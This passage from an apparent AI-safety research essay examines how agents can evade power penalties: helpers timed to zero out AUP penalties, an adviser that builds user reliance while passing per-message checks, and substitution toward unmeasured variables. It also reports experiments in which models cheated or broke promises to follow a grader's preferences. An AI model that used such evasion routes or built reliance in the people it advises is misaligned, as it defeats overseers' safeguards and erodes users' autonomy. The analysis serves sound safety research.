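An agent can make the formal measure of its power stop tracking its actual power, and Turner described this general problem as the main open challenge for impact measures. Later in 2020 he proposed dropping the auxiliary goal and measuring attainable value for the task itself. He reasoned that an agent usually gains power because power helps with its task. If the penalty applies to any increase in the agent's ability to do the task, a helper that keeps the measured ability down should also keep it from doing better at the task.

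In the reply, which Turner credits to Armstrong and another commenter, the robot avoids the penalty by timing the helper's actions. If the helper is finished on schedule, it is programmed to hold the robot back for one turn and then pursue the task. If it is finished one turn late, it starts on the task immediately. One turn is lost whether the robot keeps building or pauses for a turn, so the attainable value is the same. The penalty compares these two options, so it is zero. Once the helper is finished, the robot can avoid any further penalty by doing nothing.

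Turner broadly agreed with Armstrong that the underlying weakness is the agent's ability to restrict its own future actions. He thought the approach could still work, because earlier objections to AUP had turned out to concern design choices he could change. But this problem had survived several rounds of repairs, which he took as some, but not strong, evidence that it is harder than the others.

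Off-switches have a similar problem. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) considers an agent that runs a car factory and can build a second assembly line controlled by a helper. The helper can be built to obey a stop signal or to ignore it. One version of the agent is indifferent to building a helper that nobody can stop. A modified version avoids building one but gains a weak incentive to lobby, which it can do without building a machine if people act on what it tells them.

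### An adviser that can only talk

Boxing, a long-standing approach in AI safety, tries to make a system safe by restricting its connections to the world. In the strictest version, the system can only answer questions, and people remain free to ignore the answers. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, examines what happens to this protection when people gradually stop ignoring the answers.

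His everyday example is driving directions. A driver checks the assistant's suggestions at first, but stops because they are usually right. A year later, the driver follows every turn and couldn't work out the route alone. The driver still wants to go to the same places, but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

The model has two equations. The first describes behaviour:

$$P(x_{t+1}=y)=(1-\varepsilon_t)\,T_0(y\mid x_t)+\varepsilon_t\,D(y\mid x_t,m_t)$$

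Here x is the state of the person's world, m is the adviser's message, and the left side is the probability that the next state is y. With probability 1 − ε the person does what they would have done anyway, and T₀ gives the probability of y in that case. With probability ε they do what the message directs, and D gives the probability of y. At ε = 0 the person ignores the adviser, and at ε = 1 the adviser in effect acts through the person.

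The second equation describes reliance:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t+\eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

η(m) is how strongly a message m builds reliance. Oberman gives flattering and engaging messages as examples of high η. The factor 1 − ε is the room left for reliance to grow, and δ is the rate at which reliance fades. If every message has η = 0.1 and δ is 0.05, reliance approaches two thirds. If δ is 0, it approaches 1.

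Oberman's main modelling choice is to treat ε as part of the state. A designer who measures ε once, before people start using the adviser, treats it as a fixed property of the connection, but in Oberman's model the adviser's messages change it. He compares this to acquiring resources, since an adviser can use its influence to gain more later. Reliance therefore plays the same role as the scheduling agent's balance of coins.

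Oberman measures the person's power as the most value they can guarantee for a goal, whatever messages the adviser sends. He proves that, for any goal, this guaranteed value never rises as ε grows. The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done alone. Without that assumption, greater compliance could work against the adviser. For example, if A serves the adviser's goal better than B but its only possible message is "do B", the adviser does better when the person ignores it.

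The guarantee can fall even when no harm occurs. An adviser that always recommends what the person would have chosen leaves their life unchanged. But at ε = 0.6, the person could resist a change in the adviser's behaviour only 40% of the time.

### When it pays to build reliance

In Oberman's model, an adviser has a reason to build reliance because its reward each round equals the user's approval of its message. The most helpful answer earns the most for its content, and a message that builds reliance earns c less because it is slightly less useful. But a user who already relies on the adviser questions its answers less and rates them higher, which adds αε to the approval in every round.

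Suppose reliance starts at zero and doesn't fade. A message that builds reliance costs c now and adds αη to the approval in every later round. With discounting, those later gains are worth αηγ/(1 − γ). The message pays for itself when this exceeds c, which happens when the discount factor γ is above a threshold. Allowing for fading at rate δ, the threshold is

$$\gamma^*=\frac{c}{\alpha\eta+c(1-\delta)}$$

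Below this level of patience, the adviser's best policy is to give the most helpful answer every time. Above it, if reliance doesn't fade, the best policy is to build reliance at the start and then stop, because each further message adds less reliance. Oberman gives an example with α = 1 and both c and η equal to 0.1, where the threshold is 0.5. At γ = 0.45 the adviser only answers. At γ = 0.55 it builds reliance for two rounds, to 0.10 and then 0.19, and answers from then on. A more patient adviser builds reliance for longer, and at γ = 0.9 it stops once reliance has reached about 0.89.

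The length of the relationship matters in a similar way. Suppose messages build reliance more slowly, with η = 0.01, while α is still 1, c still 0.1 and γ 0.95. Conversations now come in sessions, and reliance returns to zero after each one. In a 15-round session, one reliance-building message at the start brings extra approval over the 14 later rounds worth 0.097 after discounting. This is less than c, so the best policy never builds reliance. In a 16-round session, the extra approval is worth 0.102, so the best policy does build it.

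With 16 rounds, this change is small. Only the first such message earns back the reward it gives up, and it raises reliance from zero to 1%. By the same formulas, if sessions never end, the adviser would send 64 reliance-building messages in a row and raise reliance to about 47%. Changing only the length of the session can change the adviser's best policy, so a test in short sessions might reveal little about its behaviour in long ones.

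### Why checking each message can miss the change

A designer might try to limit the adviser by checking how far each message shifts the person's behaviour. The natural measure is total variation, the largest difference the message makes to the probability of any event. In Oberman's model the shift is

$$\varepsilon_t\,\lVert J_m-J_0\rVert_{TV}$$

where J₀ is the distribution over what the person would do and what would follow from it, and J_m is the same distribution if they obey the message.

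This can be zero in two ways. A new user who ignores the adviser has ε = 0, so no message shifts their behaviour. If a message recommends what the person was going to do anyway, J_m and J₀ are the same. In either case, the message can still have a high η. For example, if an assistant warmly recommends a driver's usual route every morning, the driver's behaviour doesn't change, but the driver gets used to following the assistant.

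Suppose ten such messages each have η = 0.1 and reliance doesn't fade. The check returns zero for all ten, while reliance rises from 0 to 0.65. If the eleventh message recommends a different route, it can shift the driver's behaviour by 0.65. A check with a fixed limit would flag that message, but only after the adviser had gained the influence.

The safety check that Oberman analyses is weaker still. It allows each message to shift behaviour by up to the current value of ε, and the formula can never give more than ε, so every message passes. He also proves that certifying low reliance at the start, without considering how patient the adviser is, cannot guarantee any limit on the eventual loss short of everything the person had.

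### Caps and memory resets

Two other safeguards do give guarantees. One is a cap that holds reliance below some fixed level, whatever happens in the conversation. With a cap of ε̄, the amount by which the adviser's influence lowers the person's guaranteed value is at most

$$\frac{\bar\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

when each round is worth between 0 and 1. This bound can be loose. At γ = 0.9 a person's total value is at most 10, and a cap of 5% still allows a loss of up to 5. The bound says something useful only if the cap is below 1 − γ, so a longer horizon needs a tighter cap.

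A cap also doesn't undo changes that have already happened. Oberman describes a world with a good state and a bad state, where a person who enters the bad state can never leave it. If the adviser always directs the person towards the bad state, a cap of 5% leaves a 95% chance of staying in the good state each round. After 50 rounds, the chance of still being in the good state is about 8%. If the cap leaves any real room for reliance to grow, the adviser also still has a reason to build it up to the cap.

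The other safeguard is to reset the relationship at regular intervals. If sessions are shorter than the threshold, no optimal adviser puts effort into building reliance, because the session ends before that effort becomes worthwhile. This removes the incentive to build reliance but doesn't limit reliance itself. A person who returns to 50% reliance after each reset could reach about 57% within a 15-round session at η = 0.01. Resets also don't undo earlier changes to the person's situation.

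Oberman describes resets as memory wipes, but ε is a property of the person, and deleting a chatbot's record of past conversations doesn't delete the user's habit of trusting it. The result about incentives assumes that reliance returns to the same level after every session. If some of the gain carries over, a short session no longer guarantees that building reliance is unprofitable. Both safeguards also have drawbacks, since a cap limits good advice along with bad, and resets lose the benefits of continuity.

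### How well the model fits people

Oberman calls the reliance equation a caricature. A single number represents all of a person's trust, although someone might follow an assistant's directions without checking and ignore its views on money. The person's wants are also fixed. The person can only obey the message or do what they would have done without it, whereas a real driver might infer from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that his bounds overstate the loss for someone who can respond in this way, but it is an open question whether such a person's guarantee falls steadily as ε rises.

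Oberman also deliberately makes reliance in the equation independent of the quality of the advice, because he wants guarantees that hold in the worst case. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this assumption. The researchers had students answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a language model instructed to argue for right or wrong answers. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. When a consistently accurate model disagreed with these students, it persuaded them 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. For a consistently inaccurate model, the rate fell from 56% to 35%.

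So when people get feedback, bad advice can reduce their reliance, which Oberman's equation doesn't allow. Without feedback, the results are closer to his assumption. Students who never learned the correct answers still accepted a consistently wrong model's position 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a consistently right one. Jones and colleagues also found that reliance tended to start high and fall only with evidence of errors. Oberman's examples mostly start from zero reliance, so they may exaggerate how much an adviser must do to gain influence.

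Some evidence suggests that the style of a message affects reliance. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,364 people were assigned to discuss personal topics with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI, for three weeks. Compared with the neutral AI, the flattering one narrowed the gap between people's inclination to seek advice from AI and from those close to them by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. This small effect appeared early and persisted, so it doesn't look much like the gradual accumulation in Oberman's equation.

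The link between reliance and approval is harder to test. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that the AI might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. The most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion were rated positively more often than average. This is what we would expect if reward rises with reliance, but it is a correlation, and the flagged conversations include problems other than reliance.

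Oberman's model also omits the loss of skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), experiments with 1,222 people found that those who had used AI help and then lost it did worse, and gave up more often, than those who had never had it. Such a person is less able to work alone even if their reliance returns to zero. Neither a cap nor a reset addresses this loss, which can happen even if the adviser has no incentive to cause it.

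### Could a power measure count reliance?

Reliance is easier to include in AUP than Armstrong's helper, at least in theory. In Oberman's smallest example, the person chooses each round between a hard task they value and an easier alternative. Suppose the designer adds an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 whenever the person picks the easier task, and gives the measure both of Oberman's equations. With η = 0.01, γ = 0.95 and no fading, an adviser that starts with no influence has an attainable value of 3.19 for this goal. A single reliance-building message raises that by about 5%, to 3.36. AUP would register the increase before the person had changed any decision.

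The calculation works because the designer already knows η. For a real adviser, someone would have to estimate how much each message changes a particular person's willingness to follow the next one. The experiments with students suggest that this change depends on whether the person learns that the advice was wrong, and the adviser's messages alone do not show whether that happened. If the designer's model sets η to zero for friendly messages that recommend the usual route, the adviser's measured power will stay the same while its influence grows.

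## Does a penalty push power into omitted variables?

If the penalty doesn't measure an adviser's influence over a person, the adviser can build up that influence without being penalized. It has a reason to do so only if the influence helps it earn reward. Similarly, the office robot may be able to place orders on the supply account, but it has no use for the money if its task is to carry parcels between rooms and nothing for sale would help.

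A penalty can also give an agent a new reason to use means the penalty doesn't measure. If the agent can do the same job by measured or unmeasured means, penalising the measured ones makes the unmeasured ones more attractive by comparison. Economists call this substitution, and it usually happens when one of two competing goods is taxed.

### A worked example of substitution

Suppose, as an invented illustration, that z units of effective control are worth 12 ln(1 + z) to an agent. The first unit is worth about 8.3 and the eleventh about 1. The agent can acquire measured control, which costs 1 per unit plus a penalty of λ, or control over an omitted variable, which costs 2 per unit and carries no penalty. Omitted control is half as effective, so the agent needs two units of it, costing 4, to do the work of one measured unit. With x measured units and y omitted units, the agent maximises

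$$12\ln\!\left(1+x+\tfrac{y}{2}\right)-(1+\lambda)\,x-2y$$

A little more effective control is worth 12/(1 + z) per unit. The agent keeps acquiring control until this equals the cheaper of the two prices, 1 + λ or 4, which gives

$$z=\frac{12}{\min(1+\lambda,\;4)}-1$$

| Penalty λ | Cheapest price | Effective control z | Measured units | Omitted units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
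| 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 to 2 | 4 to 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 100 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

As λ rises to 3, the penalty cuts the agent's control from 11 to 2, as the designer wants. At exactly 3, the agent is indifferent between measured and omitted control. Above 3, it holds all its control as four omitted units. Its measured power is then zero, so the penalty is also zero and raising λ further changes nothing. A designer who looks only at measured power might conclude that the penalty had removed all the agent's control.

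Without the omitted variable, a penalty of 5 would reduce z to 1 and a penalty of 11 would reduce it to zero. The omitted variable sets a floor on the agent's control that the penalty can't lower. If access restrictions raised the cost of omitted control from 2 to 3 per unit, the floor would fall from 2 to 1, and at a cost of 6 it would disappear. So restricting access to a variable can reduce the agent's control even if nobody measures that variable.

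Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the general pattern in *Nearest unblocked strategy*. In its example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy and then find it planning to give them heroin. When they penalise that, it plans to use cocaine instead, and when they penalise every listed drug, it plans to invent a new one. Later it considers building a separate machine to administer heroin, paying people to do it, and advertising heroin so that people take it voluntarily. The last few plans involve the same kinds of omitted variable as Armstrong's helper and Oberman's adviser.

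The story is hypothetical, and one commenter on the page doubted that anyone sensible would build a system that maximises something subject to improvised penalties. But in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2026) describes a similar pattern in current models, which sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly.

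### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

The worked example has two kinds of control with fixed prices. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result about incomplete objectives. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. A robot pursues a proxy, which is an objective that rises with some of these attributes and ignores the others. Every attribute has a lowest possible value, and resources are limited, so that

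$$C(s)\le 0$$

where s lists the value of every attribute and C is a continuous function that rises with each of them.

Their first theorem states that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value in that state. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy's value, so the robot couldn't have finished optimising.

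Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content to users. People value the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, and the designers reward only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the others at 7 each, for a total of 16. If the system shifts resources evenly towards the two rewarded attributes, the total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls, and if no attribute can go below zero, it ends at about 14.1, with diversity and well-being at zero. The sum of the two rewarded attributes rises throughout, so good early results don't guarantee good later ones.

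Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving an attribute to its minimum isn't always bad, but their second theorem gives a condition under which it can be arbitrarily bad. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and provide at least that much utility is compact. This roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction either violates the constraint or lowers utility below that level. If the condition holds and an ignored attribute can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually reduces people's utility to any given level, however low.

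In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth points out how much depends on that proviso. He imagines a world with two attributes, happiness and beauty, neither of which can fall below zero. Optimizing a proxy that counts only happiness leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This lowers the total for people who start with 3 units of each, from 6 to 4.25, but raises it from 4 for people who start with 2 of each, because the robot runs out of beauty to sacrifice before it does any net harm. Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility scale with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can fail on such scales too.

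He suggests a different condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some ignored attribute is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. If both hold, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. People's ability to switch off an AI system might meet this condition. They have some of that ability now, and it seems doubtful that more of anything else would compensate them for losing it entirely.

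### From people's losses to the agent's gains

These theorems are about things people value, which don't include the agent's own power. To apply them to a power penalty, suppose the office staff value their control over the supply account. The robot's reward counts parcels delivered and subtracts its measured power over the rooms and the cabinet, but it ignores who controls the account. If the robot could always use more of the account's money to speed up deliveries or avoid a penalised action, the first theorem applies, and the staff's control of the account falls to its minimum.

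The robot's control over omitted variables need not rise by the same amount. It might spend all the money on a faster cart, and then nobody has the money. It might stack parcels in a corridor so the staff can't use it, without gaining any new ability itself. The robot's control rises only if more control helps it earn reward. That gain comes at people's expense only if they and the robot compete for the same resource. If the robot downloads a public map, it becomes more capable and nobody loses anything, so the theorem doesn't apply. The quantity that falls in these theorems is closer to a measure of people's power, such as the one proposed in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, than to a measure of the agent's power.

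The theorem also predicts a more extreme outcome than the worked example, in which the agent stopped at four omitted units. The theorem assumes that taking a little more from an ignored attribute always frees something the agent can use. In the example, the agent loses 2 for each omitted unit it takes, and beyond the fourth it loses more than it gains. Real agents usually face similar losses, such as lost time or a higher risk of detection. So it is safer to predict that a penalty will increase an agent's control over an omitted variable than to predict that the agent will take all the control it can.

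Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the harm disappears if the robot keeps every ignored attribute at its starting value. People can then give it a proxy that matches their utility as long as those attributes stay fixed, so any rise in the proxy is a real gain. In the worked example, omitted control would stay at zero, so a penalty of 11 would remove all the agent's control. But the robot would have to avoid affecting a large and mostly unknown set of attributes, which a penalty based on a list of features doesn't require.

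They also consider letting people replace the proxy as the world changes. If the robot might sacrifice a great deal of an ignored attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, switching it off immediately is safest. If it gives up ignored attributes only to the extent that this serves the proxy, people can do better by rewarding the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources, then choosing again before the robot has changed the world too much. Neth objects that people would then need to be able to measure every attribute, when they usually rely on a proxy because they can't.

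### An agent that knows every attribute

Even a complete list of attributes doesn't guarantee a good outcome. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies agents whose objectives rise with everything people value but trade the attributes off at different rates than people do. In its example, a restaurant agent's objective rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, the agent can make many cheap meals or fewer good ones. Its objective can still be highest when it sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

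Their theorem applies when the set of possible outcomes is bounded. An outcome is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. There is an objective of this kind that, with enough optimisation, leads to a result people value at some low level η or below if and only if they value at least one efficient outcome that low. So an agent that cares about every attribute will approach an efficient outcome, but people may strongly dislike it.

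Cross and colleagues prove that harmful objectives exist but do not estimate how likely training is to produce one. For such an objective to lead to the worst possible outcome, the set of possibilities must also have an unusual shape. In a simpler model, they show that a small disagreement can be enough. Two railway switches have four possible combinations of settings, one of which causes a crash. An objective can match people's values exactly for the other three and still rank the crash highest.

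In a power penalty, the corresponding mistake is to include a variable but give it too little weight. Suppose the designer in the worked example discovers the omitted variable and penalises it at a tenth of the rate for measured control. The price of effective control through that variable is then

$$2\,(2+0.1\lambda)=4+0.2\lambda$$

The agent now switches to the underweighted variable at λ = 3.75 instead of 3, with about 1.5 units of effective control. As λ increases further, its control falls slowly, to 1 at λ = 10 and to zero at λ = 40. An underweighted variable is therefore less of a problem than an omitted one, because a large enough penalty can still eliminate that control. But a penalty that large may also stop the agent from doing its task.

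### How the features of a goal affect power-seeking

An agent has a reason to seek control over an omitted variable if that control helps with its goal. Designers usually define goals through features too, and the features the reward depends on can differ from the ones the penalty measures. The theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* cover many rearrangements of a reward function, including ones that reward arbitrary states. Real reward functions depend on things a designer can observe and describe, such as points in a game. Turner later examined how this restriction changes the tendency to seek power.

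In one of Turner's examples, an agent starts in the middle of a small grid. It can go left and end up on a blank square or a triangle, or go right and end up on a blank square, a circle or a star. If each square can have its own reward, Turner's theorem guarantees that going right is optimal, counting ties, for at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function. If the reward depends only on the shape the agent is standing on, the guarantee rises to two thirds, because there are two shapes on the right and one on the left. Without that restriction, even a stronger theorem that Turner conjectured would guarantee only three fifths.

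Other features weaken the tendency. If the reward depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead, as many goals favour being dead as being alive. Turner notes that with a separate reward for every state, goals that favour staying alive could outnumber the others by 1,000 to 1 or more, because a living agent can reach many more states.

The guarantee can also fail. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's horizontal and vertical coordinates, which are both negative if it goes left and both positive if it goes right. If both weights are negative, the agent goes left, and swapping the weights doesn't change that. The tendency also disappears if goals can depend on the complete record of the agent's actions and observations, because every such goal that favours survival has a matching one that favours the opposite. If goals can depend only on the observations, the tendency returns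 strongly.

Turner also considers an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II and gets a reward based on a weighting of the resources it holds at the end. If any resource has a positive weight, the agent learns to gather it. If all the weights are negative, it learns to throw its resources away, and then has no preference between winning and losing. A commenter objected that an agent with large initial stocks might need to build up its production or defeat its opponent to get rid of them. Turner agreed that this could happen in some games, but not in the standard version of StarCraft II.

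This objection matters for power penalties because a penalty on measured resources acts like a negative weight. An agent with a large measured balance might acquire unmeasured control to reduce that balance. To predict whether this will happen, a designer has to know how the omitted variable would help the agent change the features its reward depends on.

### Do trained agents pursue their reward?

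These arguments all assume that the agent maximises its reward minus the penalty. Turner has since warned against thinking of AI systems trained by reinforcement learning this way. In such training, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If people reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its ability to recognise rubbish and its habit of picking it up. The robot may come to value tidy rooms, or simply have tidy habits, without caring about the reward. In a note added to his work on features, Turner wrote that its narrow technical claims were correct but practically irrelevant to AI alignment.

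A penalty used in training can also lead to substitution, even in an agent that doesn't care about reward. A robot that loses reward whenever it opens the cabinet may just learn to leave the cabinet alone, without looking for an equivalent that carries no penalty. But if it happens to order supplies during training and this improves its score, training will make it do so more often. Turner distinguishes between an AI that values reward for its own sake and one that finds unintended ways to score well, and he says the latter is common in leading models. Training can reinforce only behaviour that the agent tries, whereas an agent that plans around the penalty could find a substitute it has never used.

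Some recent evidence suggests that training can make models pay attention to what earns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on made-up documents about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks while company leaders preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that forced them to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and completing the task.

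The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The tendency to follow the grader's preferences also increased during training, on average across 14 coding evaluations. In a separate test, training another model to cheat for reward raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

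None of these tests involved a power penalty, and Højmark and colleagues stress that reward-seeking can depend on the context. A model might reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation. Still, the late version's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. If such an agent learned which features a penalty measures, it could have a reason to gain power through the features the penalty leaves out.

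Turner now considers it more likely than he did in 2022 that models will pursue reward for its own sake, because language models know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that standard training won't produce a model that reliably prefers increasing the reward signal to completing its task. The o3 results don't contradict this, because the experiment tested whether models follow a grader's preferences, not whether they tamper with its scores.

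The variety of training tasks may also matter. Højmark and colleagues expect that more reinforcement learning will encourage models to attend to the grader, because this strategy scores well across many tasks. Similarly, in the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the tasks are diverse enough. If the same holds in real training, a robot trained only to make deliveries would be less likely to plan around its penalty than a general-purpose agent trained on many kinds of work.

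### When to expect no pressure

In the worked example, the agent could replace measured control with omitted control, but often the two are useful only together. Suppose each unit of effective control requires one measured unit and one omitted unit, at a combined price of 3 + λ. The agent then holds three units of each at λ = 0, one of each at λ = 3, and none at λ = 9. The penalty reduces both kinds of control, even though it measures only one. Similarly, the scheduling agent would have no reason to save coins if they were useful only for buying access to new routes and a penalty made those routes not worth having.

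A goal that requires little control limits how much an agent will substitute. If the agent in the worked example needed one unit of effective control and had no use for more, it would still switch to the omitted variable once λ was above 3, but would stop at two omitted units.

Pressure also requires an agent whose behaviour responds to its goal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that an agent can tend to seek power without being optimal. It is enough that changing a parameter, such as its reward function, can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. The paper contrasts this with a rule that makes the same choice whatever the parameter is. A delivery robot that follows a fixed timetable is like that rule, so a power penalty won't push it towards the supply account or make it safer.

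Finally, a designer can sometimes rule out substitutes by checking every option. Arbital gives the example of an agent penalised for playing the centre square in tic-tac-toe. The game is small enough for a person to confirm that no other square works almost like the centre. An agent that can spend money, run software and talk to people has far too many options for anyone to check.

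## Can any finite list of features close the gap?

Nobody can check every option open to a capable agent, so a designer might instead try to list enough features to cover every important kind of control. How well this works depends on how much of the world the features describe and how many goals the designer builds from them. Both limits have a geometric explanation.

### The futures an agent can bring about

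A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and each policy leads to some pattern of future states and actions. Oberman describes the pattern by the share of discounted time that goes to each combination of a state s and an action a:

$$f(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a)$$

The shares add up to 1. With γ = 0.9, the present step accounts for 10% of the total, the next for 9%, and so on. If the office robot moves to another room now and stays there, that room gets 90% of its discounted time.

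The feasible set is all the patterns the agent could produce from its present state. It is convex: if the agent can produce two patterns, it can also produce any average of them, for example by tossing a coin at the start to decide between two policies. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that in a world with finitely many states and actions, linear constraints describe the set as a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners, usually in many more than three dimensions.

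To find a policy's value for some goal, one multiplies each share by the reward for that state and adds up the results. The attainable value is the largest total in the feasible set F:

$$V^*_R(s)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}(s)}\;\sum_{s',a} f(s',a)\,R(s')$$

Each goal corresponds to a direction, and how far the set extends in that direction determines the attainable value. If a flat board at right angles to the direction slides towards the set from outside, the point where it first touches marks how far the set extends. For a goal that gives a reward of 1 for each step in the next room, the office robot's set extends to 0.9, so the attainable value is 0.9/0.1, or 9.

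Turner and colleagues use only policies that never randomise, which gives a finite set of points instead of a solid. The best attainable value for any goal is the same, because at least one corner of the solid always achieves it. Some patterns of visiting states never affect that value. For example, if an agent can stay in either of two states, no goal makes alternating between them forever uniquely best, since staying in the better one is at least as good.

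POWER averages the feasible set's extent over many directions. Oberman also uses the set to compare states without averaging. One state is at least as powerful as another if its feasible set contains the other's, or equivalently if its attainable value is at least as high for every goal. Some states can't be ranked this way because each offers options the other lacks, as in his example of a wealthy person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who can travel.

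### Projecting the set onto the chosen features

Suppose every goal is a weighted sum of k features, where φ_j(s) is the value of feature j in state s and w_j is its weight. The value of a pattern f is then proportional to

$$\sum_{s,a} f(s,a)\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,\phi_j(s)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,\bar\phi_j(f)$$

where the barred φ_j(f) is the discounted average of feature j. The pattern may have millions of entries, but its value depends only on these k averages. Replacing each pattern in the feasible set by its k averages gives a projection of the set, much like a shadow. A sheet of paper on the floor and a box of the same length and width cast the same shadow under a light directly overhead.

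Combining the features in a more complicated way doesn't recover what the projection removes. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026), a paper on training agents with several rewards, uses a similar linear map and then applies a curved scoring function to the totals. The score still depends on the agent's behaviour only through those totals. A designer can add a combination such as "in the mail room while the cabinet is open" as a separate feature, but this makes the list longer.

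The office robot's options can be plotted with the share of time in the next room on the horizontal axis and the share of time with the cabinet open on the vertical axis. If the robot can reach any of its six states in one step, and starts in another room with the cabinet shut, it can reach every point in the square where both shares run from 0 to 0.9. Jamming the cabinet shut reduces the square to its bottom edge. The attainable value for having the cabinet open falls from 9 to 0, but the share of time in the next room can still be anything from 0 to 0.9. If the features cover only rooms, the difference can't be detected with any choice of room goals.

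Any two states whose feasible sets have equal projections onto the features also have equal attainable values for every goal built from those features, whatever else the agent controls. POWER subtracts the current reward, so for it to be equal too, the features must have the same current values in both states. Each of the delivery van's first five coins extends the projection onto routes by letting the agent reach a new route sooner. Going from five coins to 5,000 doesn't change the projection.

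A projection can also produce a ranking that doesn't exist in the full set. If the features concern only travel, the poor traveller in Oberman's example has more options than the wealthy person at home. If one full set contains another, its projection also contains the other's projection, so leaving out features cannot reverse their ranking, though it can turn a large difference into a tie.

### When a complete list exists

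A complete list is possible in a closed world, where the designer knows every possible state and the number of states is finite. The office has six states, so six features are enough, one for each state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 in the others. Any reward function over the states is a weighted sum of these six features. The projection then keeps all the information about which states the agent can bring about, so no variable in the state remains hidden. If actions matter too, the designer can use one feature for each combination of state and action.

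This can work for a board game or a small simulator. Elsewhere, one obstacle is size. A world with only 300 on-off variables has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Even with unlimited computing power, a designer would still have to know what the variables are, and some don't exist when the designer writes the list. An agent can open an account, write a program or get to know a new employee, and each of these creates something it might control.

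Any finite list of features misses some possible gain in power if the world always contains another independent thing to control. Suppose a switch in an unlisted building can change without affecting any listed feature. If two states differ only in whether the agent has the key to the building, their projections onto the listed features are equal, so the penalty readings are equal too. But the agent can operate the switch only in the state where it has the key. Adding the switch to the list fixes this case, but the same argument then applies to the next unlisted switch.

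The designer also can't tell from the readings whether the list is complete. A reading of zero could mean that the agent gained no power, or that it gained power the features don't cover.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) reports a related result by Yao that, for tasks too open-ended for a finite description, no finite list of prohibited behaviours can exactly match a test of what the agent is trying to achieve. That result concerns intentions rather than power, and *The Specification Trap* says that specifications can still be useful. An incomplete list of features can likewise catch many gains in power, but the designer has no guarantee that it catches all of them.

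### Goals between the measured directions

Even with a complete list of features, AUP still has blind spots because it uses a finite number of auxiliary goals. Each goal measures how far the feasible set extends in one direction, and two different feasible sets can extend equally far in all the chosen directions.

With two features, one can compare a disc of radius 1 with the regular polygon that fits tightly around it. A real feasible set in a finite world has corners, so the disc stands for a polygon with a very large number of sides. If there is one auxiliary goal at right angles to each side of the outer polygon, the two shapes have the same attainable value for every goal. At its corners, however, the polygon reaches further:

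| Auxiliary goals | Reach of the disc | Reach of the polygon |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 1 | 1.02 |

With two features, 16 well-spaced goals leave a hidden difference of only 2% between these shapes. The problem is much worse with many features. Suppose there are 100 features and 200 goals, with one goal for raising each feature and one for lowering it. A ball of radius 1 and the cube that fits around it reach equally far toward all 200 goals. But toward a goal that rewards all 100 features equally, the cube reaches √100 = 10 times as far as the ball.

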